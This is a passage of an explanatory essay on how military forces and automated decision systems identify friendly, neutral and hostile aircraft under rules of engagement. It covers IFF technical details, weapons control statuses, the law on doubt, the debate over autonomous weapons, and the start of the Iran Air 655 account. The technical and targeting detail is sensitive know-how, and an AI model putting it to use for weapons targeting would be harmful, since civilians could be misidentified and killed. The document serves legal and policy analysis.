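# Rules of engagement and the identification of friendly, neutral and hostile objects by automated decision systems

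## What has to be identified, and with what evidence

Combat identification means finding out what a detected object, such as an aircraft, ship, vehicle or building, is and whose side it is on, well enough to decide whether to attack it. For most of history soldiers did this by eye, with help from uniforms, flags and painted insignia. In the late 1930s radar began to show aircraft at night, in cloud and far beyond the range of sight, but only as blobs that gave their position and not their side. Long-range missiles followed, and a crew can now destroy something that nobody on its side has seen.

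A crew can mistake a friend, a neutral or a civilian for an enemy and shoot, or mistake an enemy for something harmless and let it through. Rules of engagement (ROE) are the orders from a state or commander on when, where, how and against what a unit may use force. They set how much of one risk to accept to avoid the other.

Fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied troops, prompted much of the official literature. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, and a congressional committee asked Congress's technical advisers to study the problem. *Who Goes There* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, was the resulting report. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, and the National Audit Office's *Combat Identification* (2002), a review of the British defence ministry, examined the same question. The equipment in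 these studies is out of date, but their explanation of why identification is hard is much less so.

### From a radar return to a decision to fire

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an echo 90 kilometres away. Detection means separating that echo from noise, waves and birds. Over the next few sweeps, the ship's software links successive echoes into a track, a numbered, running record of one object's position, course, speed and perhaps altitude. Classification then determines what kind of object it is, such as an airliner, fighter, helicopter or missile. Identification is a separate step that labels the object friendly, neutral, hostile or still unknown. Before any decision to shoot, someone compares that label with the rules of engagement (ROE). Whether the ROE permit firing may depend on hostile intent, which is a threat of imminent force inferred from behaviour, or on the weapons control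 status, the standing order on how freely air defence units may fire.

*Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the 1993 study, describes the same narrowing for a tank gunner who sees a warm blob in a thermal sight. The gunner has to work out whether it is a rock or a vehicle, whether it has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier, and whether it is foreign-built or American. If allies also drive foreign-built tanks, the gunner still has to work out whose it is. Only this last question is about which side the vehicle belongs to, and good answers to all the others can leave it unresolved. Even a vehicle that is certainly an enemy's may be out of range, or less urgent than a nearer one.

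Software commonly detects and tracks objects, sends electronic identity queries, attaches the replies to tracks and, in many systems, proposes a class and an identity. In the Defense Science Board's flow chart of the process, several sources, each with some probability of being right, feed a "fusion" step that yields one of four declarations: friendly, hostile, neutral or don't know. The chart assigns this step to "Human and/or Computer". The ROE, which may include numerical thresholds, then convert the declaration into a firing decision. By 1996 the Board considered the burden on people of merging the information and deciding excessive, and wanted automated procedures.

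Misidentification is often only one of several faults that lead to a fratricide. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire fratricides in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Poor coordination accounted for 45 percent, misidentification of the target for 26 percent, inexperience for 19 percent and unknown factors for the rest. Correct information at any step might have stopped the attack, so advocates of better radios and advocates of better sensors could each argue that their equipment would prevent most of the same deaths.

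### The labels on the screen

NATO forces label tracks with a fixed set of terms. The US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014) takes its definitions from a NATO agreement, STANAG 1241. Newer symbol standards exist, including NATO's edition (2023), but the 2014 text sets the terms out plainly.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The track has not yet gone through identification |
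| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but has not identified it |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behaviour or origin support an assumption that it is a friend |
| Friend | It belongs to a declared, presumed or recognised friendly nation, faction or group |
| Neutral | Characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | It is potentially hostile because of its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality |
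| Hostile | Characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces |

In the standard, pending means that an object is waiting to be identified, and does not count as an identity. Unknown describes the state of the operator's knowledge, not a class of aircraft. Under the definition of hostile, the label "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage", so permission to fire is separate from the label.

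The list also has no "assumed neutral", although "assumed friend" and "suspect" let an operator record a leaning towards friend or enemy. An operator who thinks a track is probably an airliner must either commit to neutral or leave it among the unknowns. A track that behaves like an airliner can still be labelled suspect. The standard calls a suspect aircraft a "zombie" if it conforms to air traffic control rules or follows a recognised traffic pattern. Suspect and hostile symbols are both red, with different frames, so colour alone does not show which label a track has. Civilian objects may have a purple fill, unless they are labelled suspect or hostile, in which case they are also red.

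The word "neutral" has three uses. On the screen, it is a judgement about one track. In the law of neutrality, it describes a state that takes no part in a war, and that state's ships and aircraft. In loose speech, people also use it for civilian objects, which the law of armed conflict defines as all objects that are not military objectives. An object can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. A warplane of a state outside the war is neutral in law but is not civilian. An airliner registered in an enemy country is ordinarily a civilian object although its state is a party to the war, and an airliner from an allied country may carry the label "friend". A school in enemy territory is civilian, but the labels "friend" and "neutral" hardly apply to it. From here on, "neutral" means the track label unless the text says otherwise.

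### What a reply proves, and what silence does not

Evidence of an object's identity comes from its cooperation, from procedures agreed in advance, and from what sensors can detect without that cooperation.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the main cooperative method. An interrogator, aimed along the radar beam, transmits a query at 1,030 megahertz, and a transponder on the aircraft replies at 1,090. In the Mark XII system that the Office of Technology Assessment describes, the query is a pair of pulses whose spacing sets the mode, with 3 microseconds for Mode 1, 5 for Mode 2 and 8 for Mode 3. The reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which gives 4,096 possible codes. Civil air traffic control uses the same frequencies, and its Mode A is identical to military Mode 3. A Mode 3 reply therefore shows that a working transponder is present and set to some code, but not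 whether the aircraft is military or civil.

Proving that an object is friendly requires encryption. In Mode 4, which NATO forces have since replaced with Mode 5, the query contained up to 32 enciphered pulses, and a transponder ignored any query that failed the check. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, unless an enemy has copied or guessed it. No equivalent reply exists for enemies. *Avoiding Fratricide* observes that question-and-answer systems identify only friends, so they separate friends from everything else.

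"Everything else" is a large and mostly innocent category. Airliners carry no military cipher keys. A friend's transponder may have failed, or its keys may be out of date; crews of the Mark XII era loaded them by hand from printed lists. An ally may never have bought the system, and in 1993 most American allies did not use the Mark XII widely. Jamming can block the exchange. Pilots also switch the equipment off. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so when entering enemy airspace over Vietnam, because they feared that any query, even a friendly one, would trigger a reply and reveal them. The office's study also noted that where one side controls the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably a friend.

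Procedural evidence comes from whether an object is following an expected route at the expected time. Commanders set safe corridors, altitudes and timings, while airlines file flight plans and follow published routes. NATO air defenders used to divide the sky into missile zones, from which they excluded all friendly aircraft, and fighter zones, where missile crews did not routinely engage anything. The method is cheap and needs no equipment on the target, but it shows only that an object is where a friendly aircraft or an airliner should be. An enemy can watch the corridors and fly down one, so commanders have to keep moving them. Friendly forces can also get lost. In the Gulf War, American personnel carriers strayed across the direction of advance, so other American troops mistook them for Iraqis.

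The zones also waste weapons. The Patriot missile's range was so long that in Europe it left little airspace for fighters alone. In the early 1990s the US services tested letting missiles and fighters share one zone, and the Defense Science Board reports "fratricide" rates above 30 percent in some trials. The Board did not treat the figure as a reliable absolute rate, because crews had hardly practised such a complex scheme, but it does show that separate zones had done much to prevent fratricide.

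Only non-cooperative methods can provide positive evidence of an enemy. The simplest is to listen for radar transmissions, since every radar has characteristic frequencies and pulse patterns. Another, jet engine modulation, relies on radar reflections from the spinning fan blades inside an engine intake, which shift the beam's frequency slightly in a pattern typical of that engine. This should at least separate fighters, which have small, fast fans, from transports, which have large, slow ones. But different aircraft can share an engine, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. High-resolution radar can reveal an aircraft's shape. An ordinary pulse lasts about a microsecond and is some 300 metres long, so an aircraft returns a blob. A pulse of a few nanoseconds is a metre or so long and can pick out separate surfaces.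 The software then needs a library of every relevant aircraft from every angle, and different types look alike from some angles.

Most of these techniques strictly classify an object by type, and inferring its side requires a further assumption about who operates that type. The assumption was safe when NATO and the Warsaw Pact each flew their own aircraft. It was unsafe in the Gulf War, when Syrian allies had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq and France flew the same French-made aircraft. Behaviour, such as speed, a descent or a turn towards a ship, is also non-cooperative evidence, and is the most open to interpretation.

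Each kind of evidence fails differently, so careful forces require several at once. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition pilots in 1991 needed three things before firing at another aircraft: no friendly IFF reply, a positive sign that the target was hostile, and agreement from a source outside the cockpit, such as an AWACS radar plane. No aircraft fell to friendly fire in that war, but it was a mild test of these rules because the Iraqi air force posed little threat and surface-to-air crews could hold their fire.

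### One object, two tracks

Few units now rely on their own sensors alone. Data links such as Link 16, a radio network with standard message formats, let ships, aircraft and missile batteries share their tracks, so a battery that cannot recognise an enemy itself can receive an identification from a radar plane. In principle, knowing where all friendly units are would solve most of the identification problem.

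The network still has to match reports that refer to the same aircraft. If an alignment error or a delay makes two radars place one aircraft in slightly different positions, the software may record two aircraft and give each a track number, and the two tracks can then carry different identities. The software can also make the opposite error and merge two aircraft into one track. A track can also break. A radar plane may detect a fighter taking off from an enemy airfield, which is some of the best evidence that it is hostile, then lose it behind a mountain or alongside a friendly aircraft. When a distinct echo reappears, the radar data don't show where that aircraft came from.

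*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022), a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes software for this problem. When the tracks of an adversary and a civilian cross and it is no longer clear which is which, the software gives both tracks the same blended, ambiguous identity until new evidence arrives. If that evidence shows that one is civilian, the software labels the other as the adversary. This inference shortens the time to a targeting decision, but it is reliable only if there were exactly two objects and both original labels were right. "Track stitching", in which a new track inherits the history of one that had dropped out, including its origin and presumed intent, carries a similar risk because a wrong stitch assigns one object's history to another.

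The way software combines evidence can also produce unjustified certainty. In Farrell's example, one doctor gives a patient a 99 percent chance of migraine and a 1 percent chance of stroke, while another gives 99 percent to allergies and 1 percent to stroke. Two standard methods, Bayesian inference and Dempster–Shafer combination, multiply the judgements, discard the contradictory combinations and rescale what is left. Only stroke remains, and rescaling raises its product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to 100 percent. The transferable belief model omits the rescaling, so it leaves 0.0001 on stroke and assigns the other 0.9999 to "none of these". Similarly, if a radar signature and a radio intercept disagree, combining them can yield a confident label that neither supports. The disagreement might equally mean that one piece of evidence belongs to a different track. For that case Farrell uses a looser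 rule, which assumes only that at least one source is reliable.

### Who does the deciding

People and machines divide this work in roughly three ways. In the first, the machine recommends and a person must act before anything fires. Such software is a decision-support system, no matter how much of the identifying it does. In the second, the machine will fire unless a person vetoes it in time. In the third, once someone has switched the machine on, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, and the second arrangement also meets it if nobody uses the veto. Some air defence systems offer more than one of these modes, and crews choose according to how many missiles they expect and how fast.

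An operator's formal authority to decide can be misleading. Someone who has ten seconds to respond and sees a red symbol and a recommendation, but not the underlying evidence, has little basis for a decision. Psychologists call the tendency to accept such output without checking it "automation bias". It matters more as software takes over the work of combining evidence, because the operator then receives a conclusion instead of the separate clues that earlier crews received.

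### Mixed environments and the price of caution

Identification is easiest in a war with a front line, where civil aviation has stopped and each side flies its own equipment. An environment is mixed when those conditions fail, as when airliners cross the area, fishing boats share the water with fast attack craft, coalition partners lack each other's cipher keys, or both sides fly the same type of aircraft. Often there is no declared war. Officers told the Defense Science Board that such unfocused situations worried them more than full-scale war. The Board pointed out that two notorious failures, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by USS *Vincennes* in 1988 and of American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994, both happened outside full-scale war.

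All three official studies warn that demanding more proof before firing has drawbacks. *Avoiding Fratricide* plots losses against the strictness of the safeguards. As safeguards tighten, deaths from friendly fire fall and deaths from enemy fire rise, so total losses are lowest at some intermediate level of strictness. That level depends on what is at stake. A single attacker that gets through can cripple an aircraft carrier, so during hostilities US Navy fighter crews presumed an approaching aircraft hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least non-threatening. Over a wide land area with several layers of defence, the next layer could stop an attacker that the first let pass, so defenders presumed an unknown aircraft friendly until they had evidence against it. The National Audit Office found that British forces had in some cases accepted that important equipment would be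 less useful in order to keep the risk of fratricide down. American F/A-18s missed part of the 1991 air war because they could not meet the three-proof rule, and the Pentagon later spent more than $200 million fitting 450 of them with interrogators.

Better identification lowers the whole curve and moves its minimum toward looser rules. The Defense Science Board acknowledges that a commander with better tools can fire more freely, so some of the gain in accuracy goes into more shooting. This can still benefit soldiers on the commander's own side, because fewer of them die in total. But both studies' curves count only those soldiers. Although the Board's text mentions the need to avoid attacking neutrals, the curves leave out deaths among airline passengers, so a rule that minimises total losses by that measure could be a poor one in airspace with many airliners.

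## How the rules turn an unknown object into a target or a protected one

Governments and commanders largely decide in advance how much proof a missile crew needs before it fires, and they issue these decisions as rules of engagement. Two crews with the same radar picture can therefore have opposite instructions, one to treat an unknown object as a threat and the other to leave it alone.

### Law, policy and mission

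ROE cannot permit an attack that the law of armed conflict forbids. Governments narrow what the law allows for political reasons, and commanders narrow it further to suit a mission. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for US military lawyers, gives examples of both. A government may rule out certain targets or weapons to avoid escalation or to influence opinion abroad. A unit on a training exercise overseas may have authority to use force only in self-defence.

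Real ROE are usually secret, which makes it hard for allies to train together. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides public sample rules from which any country can build its own. It has separate series on attacking hostile forces, identifying targets and dealing with neutrals, so whoever drafts the orders has to settle each question separately. Countries will still reach different answers, so ships in the same coalition can be watching the same track under different rules. ROE are binding commands in some armed forces and guidance in others, and some governments accept less harm to civilians than the law would tolerate.

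American forces start from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), much of which is secret, though the main text on self-defence is public. Commanders then add "supplemental measures" for each operation. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, the measures that need approval from the president, the defence secretary or a regional commander generally permit something otherwise forbidden, while those open to lower commanders only add restrictions. None of them can take away a unit's right to defend itself, so a crew with no permission to attack anything may still fire if it judges that an attack on it is imminent.

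### Status and conduct

An object can become a target because of whose it is or because of what it is doing.

Targeting by status begins when a competent authority declares a force hostile. American units may then attack its members without waiting for a threatening act, unless those members are surrendering or are out of action because of wounds or sickness. An enemy bomber flying home after a raid is therefore a target. The attacking unit must still establish that the aircraft belongs to the enemy, because the decision to attack depends on identifying it correctly.

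A unit may target an object for its conduct even if no one has declared it hostile or, strictly speaking, identified it. The standing rules let a unit respond to a hostile act or to hostile intent. A hostile act is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that those forces have orders to protect. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. Both definitions also cover force, actual or threatened, that would prevent or impede the forces' mission.

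Identifying hostile intent requires a prediction, whereas a hostile act has at least begun and can be observed. The public definition lists no behaviours that prove hostile intent. Any level of command can make the judgement, based on all the facts known to the forces at the time, and "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A unit that finds hostile intent should try to calm the situation if time permits, but it has no duty to do so. It may respond with more force than the threat involves, but no more than it needs to respond decisively.

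In practice, crews look for signs such as a fast descent towards the ship, a fire-control radar locking on, or no reply to radio warnings. All but the radar lock have common innocent explanations. A pilot may be descending to land, or listening to a different frequency.

Cole and colleagues describe self-defence more narrowly, as force against "attack or imminent attack", without the American extension to interference with a mission. Their handbook follows what they consider the more common approach, treating hostile act and hostile intent as part of self-defence, as the American rules do. Some countries instead tie the two terms to the mission, and some do not regulate self-defence through ROE at all. These differences affect who decides how to treat an unknown object. An American commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against hostile intent. A government that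 treats hostile intent as a mission rule can grant or withhold the authority to act on it, and its crews then rely on their national law on self-defence.

### One aircraft under three orders

Air defence units also work under a much shorter instruction, the weapons control status. A commander can change it by radio within moments, or set one status for aeroplanes and another for helicopters or drones.

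Suppose a land-based missile battery tracks an aircraft 60 kilometres away, flying at 6,000 metres on a course that will take it over the battery. The aircraft does not answer an encrypted IFF query, matches no flight plan, and is not using any radar that the battery's receivers recognise. From this evidence, the battery's software estimates a 40 percent probability that the aircraft is hostile, 35 percent that it is neutral and 25 percent that it is friendly. The crew requires a probability of 90 percent before it accepts any label, so the track stays unknown.

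| Weapons control status | What the crew may fire at | What happens to this aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | The order permits the crew to fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has identified as hostile | The crew keeps tracking and looks for more evidence |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | The crew holds fire and reports the track |

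The sensor evidence is identical in all three rows. Under weapons free, the aircraft may be attacked because it has not answered IFF and so has not been proven friendly, even though the software gives a 60 percent chance that it is not an enemy. Weapons tight requires proof that the aircraft is an enemy. The missing IFF reply is almost worthless for that purpose, because IFF can prove only that an aircraft is friendly.

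A weapons free order is subject to the law and the rest of the ROE, and the law protects an airliner going about its normal business. A crew therefore may not fire on such an airliner once they have recognised it, although the order read literally would allow this because an airliner is neutral, not friendly. The aircraft most at risk is an airliner that nobody has recognised.

All three orders allow self-defence. If the aircraft dives towards the battery and the crew judges that the dive shows hostile intent, it may fire without asking anyone, even under weapons hold. A crew that misjudges intent can therefore fire on an aircraft that poses no threat, even under this strictest status.

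Most of this is simple to program, though a lookup table cannot handle self-defence. The software looks up the label and the status and returns permission or refusal. But before this aircraft took off, the commander who set the status had already decided how unknowns would be treated, and may have had a different threat in mind.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has two rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1), attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) requires them, when in doubt, to presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a home or school, is not contributing to military action.

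Neither rule fits an unidentified radar track well. Article 52(3) helps an airliner only once the crew knows it is one, which the battery's crew does not. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, notes that the treaty has no general presumption for objects like the one it has for people. He adds that an attack based on an unreasonable conclusion about an object is still unlawful.

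The duty to verify gives the unknown aircraft more protection. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone planning an attack or deciding to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the treaty does not protect it. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. For the battery, this could mean trying the civil IFF modes, calling air traffic control, or asking a radar plane with a better view, if time allows. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites the British manual, which extends the duty beyond headquarters to a single soldier who has discretion in how to carry out an attack.

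States disagree about how much doubt may remain after all this. Under the official Red Cross commentary on the treaty, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, but many lawyers reject this standard as unrealistic in war. According to Sari, Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial", Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The software's figure of 40 percent for the aircraft in the example is below even odds, so a Norwegian crew could not lawfully attack it on the basis of its identity, even under a weapons-free order.

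Schmitt prefers a test without a number, under which doubt bars an attack if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Sari also thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misguided, because the certainty required should depend on the military value of the attack and the harm that a mistake would do. This is sensible for a commander with time to weigh the two, but it gives little guidance to a crew with a minute left, so somebody still has to turn it into an order beforehand.

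### Neutral ships and civil aircraft

The treaty's detailed rules on attacks mainly concern civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", so naval lawyers also rely on the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), which is an expert restatement of the law, not a treaty. A neutral merchant ship or civil aircraft is protected unless it forfeits that protection, for example by taking part in the enemy's operations, or by carrying contraband and refusing to stop after a warning. Even an enemy merchant ship may be attacked only if it meets the definition of a military objective.

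The manual also requires an attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that a ship or aircraft is exempt from attack if it appears to be. The attacker can rebut the presumption by showing that the ship or aircraft is more likely than not to be contributing effectively to the enemy's military action. According to the manual's commentary, this obliges the attacker to gather and assess information before attacking. As with Article 52(3), the presumption depends on appearances. An aircraft on a published airway with a civil transponder code appears exempt, but a silent radar echo does not yet. In practice, passengers are therefore better protected the better their aircraft is identified, although their legal status is the same throughout.

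Many confrontations take place outside armed conflict, where Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, obliges states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The article preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence, so a mistaken finding of hostile intent can still lead a state to shoot down a civil aircraft in peacetime.

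### The American position

The United States has never ratified Additional Protocol I, and for years the Pentagon's Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Since its July 2023 revision, the manual has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This presumption covers all objects, including unidentified aircraft, while the one in Article 52(3) of the Protocol covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes.

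The revision does not specify how strong the contrary information must be. Sari summarises the American standard as an honest and genuine belief, held in good faith, which cannot rest on "mere speculation". This standard could allow an attack when the evidence is too weak to give a French officer reasonable certainty. Sari still cited the July 2023 edition in August 2026.

Policy has changed faster than the manual. In February 2025 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, whose staffs help commanders draft ROE. That month CBS News reported that the Trump administration had relaxed limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and widened the range of people commanders could target. In September 2025 Hegseth promised generals and admirals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".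 In March 2026, days into the war with Iran, he said the campaign had "no stupid rules of engagement".

These statements show the direction of policy but not the orders any particular crew had, because the operative rules are secret. "Loosening" can mean several things. A government can declare more groups hostile, or let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, without lowering the standard for identifying each target. It can also accept weaker evidence of identity, and only this change directly makes targets of doubtful objects that were previously protected. The self-defence rules were already permissive, so a crew that misread an aircraft's intent could shoot it down even without looser ROE.

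### Positive identification

Military orders often shorten the duty to verify to "positive identification", or PID. In NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, PID is the last step before the attack. Operators use their eyes, electronic sensors, IFF or other means to observe and analyse the target's characteristics until they are reasonably certain that this particular object, in this particular place, is a valid military objective.

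PID is an operational standard and does not appear in the treaty. Commanders use it to carry out the legal duty, and they can make it stricter than the law requires, for instance by demanding two independent sources. But an operator can meet the PID standard without satisfying the law. A single source may confirm that the building in the sight is the one on the target list without showing whether soldiers still use it. The 2026 strike on a school at Minab in Iran raised this problem. The duty to verify continues until the attack, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals state explicitly that including a target on an approved list does not fulfil it.

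The usual failure with moving targets is losing sight of them. The Norwegian manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify him again. The same check is needed when a radar track drops out and reappears.

### Whether a machine can apply these rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, holds that machines cannot make these legal determinations. It published its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with a summary and editorial updates. The ICRC argues that the rules are addressed to the humans who plan and decide upon attacks, so those humans must determine whether the attacks are lawful. A machine can carry out technical tasks, but deciding whether an object is a military objective requires judgement about a specific context.

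An autonomous weapon makes this difficult because its user does not know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the user must assess every possible strike when activating the weapon, for the whole area and period of operation. This is realistic only under tight limits, so the ICRC wants a treaty that would confine such weapons to places without civilians and to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to mistake a merchant ship for one, but a weapon that looks for utility trucks carrying soldiers may find trucks carrying refugees. The treaty would also limit how long and how widely the weapons operate, and require effective human supervision.

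Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, had argued in 2013 that existing law does not rule out autonomous weapons as such. He was answering Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. His main point was that critics had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Even a system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers could be lawful against tanks in an empty desert, though not on a road with mixed traffic. Software could weight sensor readings to calculate the likelihood that a target is lawful. He considered it harder to choose the level of doubt at which the system must not attack, because a reasonable commander accepts more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. People would have to set that level for the circumstances, and would break the law if they let the machine attack despite unreasonable doubt.

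Schmitt wrote that such weapons had not gone beyond the design stage, apart from human-supervised defences such as Aegis and Patriot. That part of his article is out of date, but the legal distinction between a weapon and its use still holds. That distinction also makes his conclusion narrower than it may sound, because a weapon that is lawful in the desert may be useless in the mixed airspace where identification is hardest.

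Sari accepts neither the ICRC's ban on delegating legal judgement nor the idea that verification is one act that either a person or a machine performs. He divides it into four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** collecting evidence about the object and its surroundings.
- **Reliability assessment:** judging how far to trust that evidence.
- **Legal characterisation:** deciding whether an object of this kind, in these circumstances, is a military objective.
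- **Individuation:** confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which the other findings apply.

His example of a modest delegation is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar emissions and dives onto a radar that matches its library. People complete the legal characterisation before launch by deciding that hostile air defence radars are military objectives and setting how certain a match must be. The weapon gathers some of the information, assesses the match and picks out the individual radar. People delegate more to a weapon that recognises vehicles with a camera and machine learning. It uses learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond.

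This division exposes a problem in the ICRC's position. The duty to verify concerns the particular object under attack, and at activation there is not yet a particular object to verify. If only people may verify, and they must finish before activation, then no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. The ICRC does not draw that conclusion. It could reply that, with strict limits on targets and places, judging every possible strike in advance is good enough. Sari holds that the law permits delegation wherever a machine can do the task to the required standard. A system that holds fire below a set level of confidence gives effect to the presumption of civilian status, whether or not it "doubts" anything. But he also reads "everything feasible" as requiring human involvement whenever people could verify with greater confidence, all else being equal.

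### The hard case of hostile intent

All three arguments concern attacks under the law of armed conflict, where the usual question is what an object is. Hostile intent is a hard test for each of them because it comes from the rules on self-defence and depends on what someone is about to do.

The ICRC's strongest argument here is that some objects become military objectives only because of the enemy's plans for them, and the clues to such plans are too varied and dependent on context for a stored target profile. An approaching pilot's intentions are hard to profile for the same reason. The ICRC's proposed limits would keep autonomous weapons out of such cases altogether, because crews rely on hostile intent mostly when they do not know what an object is and civilians may be present. An incoming missile is an easier case because it is military by nature and its flight is already a hostile act,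 but it still has to be classified correctly. The ICRC paper expressly excludes decision-support systems.

Schmitt's calculated likelihood has a different problem, because it depends on an assumption about how common attackers are, which people have to supply. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one aircraft in 1,000 on some route is an attacker, and that 90 percent of attackers and 2 percent of innocent aircraft fly straight at the ship and ignore the radio. An aircraft that behaves this way then has only about a 4 percent chance of being an attacker, because innocent aircraft are so much more numerous. If intelligence officers expect a raid and put the proportion of attackers at one in ten, the same behaviour gives 83 percent, even though the radar has measured nothing new. A machine can do this arithmetic better than a frightened crew, but a wrong warning would distort its answer as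 much as it would distort the crew's judgement. The software would at least leave a record of the assumption.

The difficulty here lies in legal characterisation, one of Sari's four tasks. A machine can gather the evidence on an approaching aircraft, and it can help to check that the track now descending is the one that ignored the warning. People can decide before launching a Harpy that hostile radars are military objectives, but they cannot decide in advance that a particular aircraft is threatening imminent force, because the conduct has not yet happened. They can only specify stand-ins for that conduct, such as speed, descent and silence, and airliners sometimes show all of these.

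By Sari's reasoning, a person should judge intent whenever there is time and the person would do it better. If only seconds remain, he would allow full delegation to a machine that can verify targets to the required standard, provided that the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. It is hard to test whether any machine meets that standard for hostile intent, because real attacks are rare and, when an aircraft turns away, there is no proof of what its pilot meant to do.

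People are unreliable judges of intent too. Schmitt cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose computers correctly showed that the Iranian airliner was climbing while the crew believed it was descending to attack.

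## Civil airliners taken for attackers: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The plane was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The *Vincennes* had the Aegis combat system, which links a powerful radar to computers that can track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official American inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's computers had recorded their data on tape, so Fogarty could compare the data from each moment with what crew members remembered.

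### Before take-off

Iran and Iraq were at war and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the US Navy had escorted tankers since 1987. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake, and Washington revised the rules of engagement to stress that a captain need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and warplanes. American intelligence warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

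Two standing instructions further increased the risk to any airliner leaving Bandar Abbas. The regional task force told its ships to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". It also warned in its supplementary ROE that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. Ships therefore started by presuming that such an airliner was hostile, and it could do little to change that by flying normally.

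By Fogarty's account, Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter on the morning of 3 July. The cruiser and another American warship closed in, got permission to engage, and opened fire at 10:13 local time. The Airbus took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. While it climbed, one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. Captain Will Rogers considered the boats the most immediate danger and watched them on his display, while an officer beside him handled the air picture.

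### Seven minutes

The tapes and testimony give the following sequence. Distances are in nautical miles from the *Vincennes*.

| Local time | Distance | Recorded altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | Radar detects the Airbus; an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 ft | The track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 ft | First warning, on the military distress frequency |
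| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | First warning on the civil frequency; an operator reports an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | Rogers tells his commander that he intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Last civil-frequency warning; reports of a descent soon follow |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

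The F-14 report was based on a transponder reply that almost certainly came from another aircraft. The Airbus sent code 6760 in Mode 3 throughout its flight and had no equipment for Mode 2, a military mode. At about 10:20 the identification supervisor announced a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

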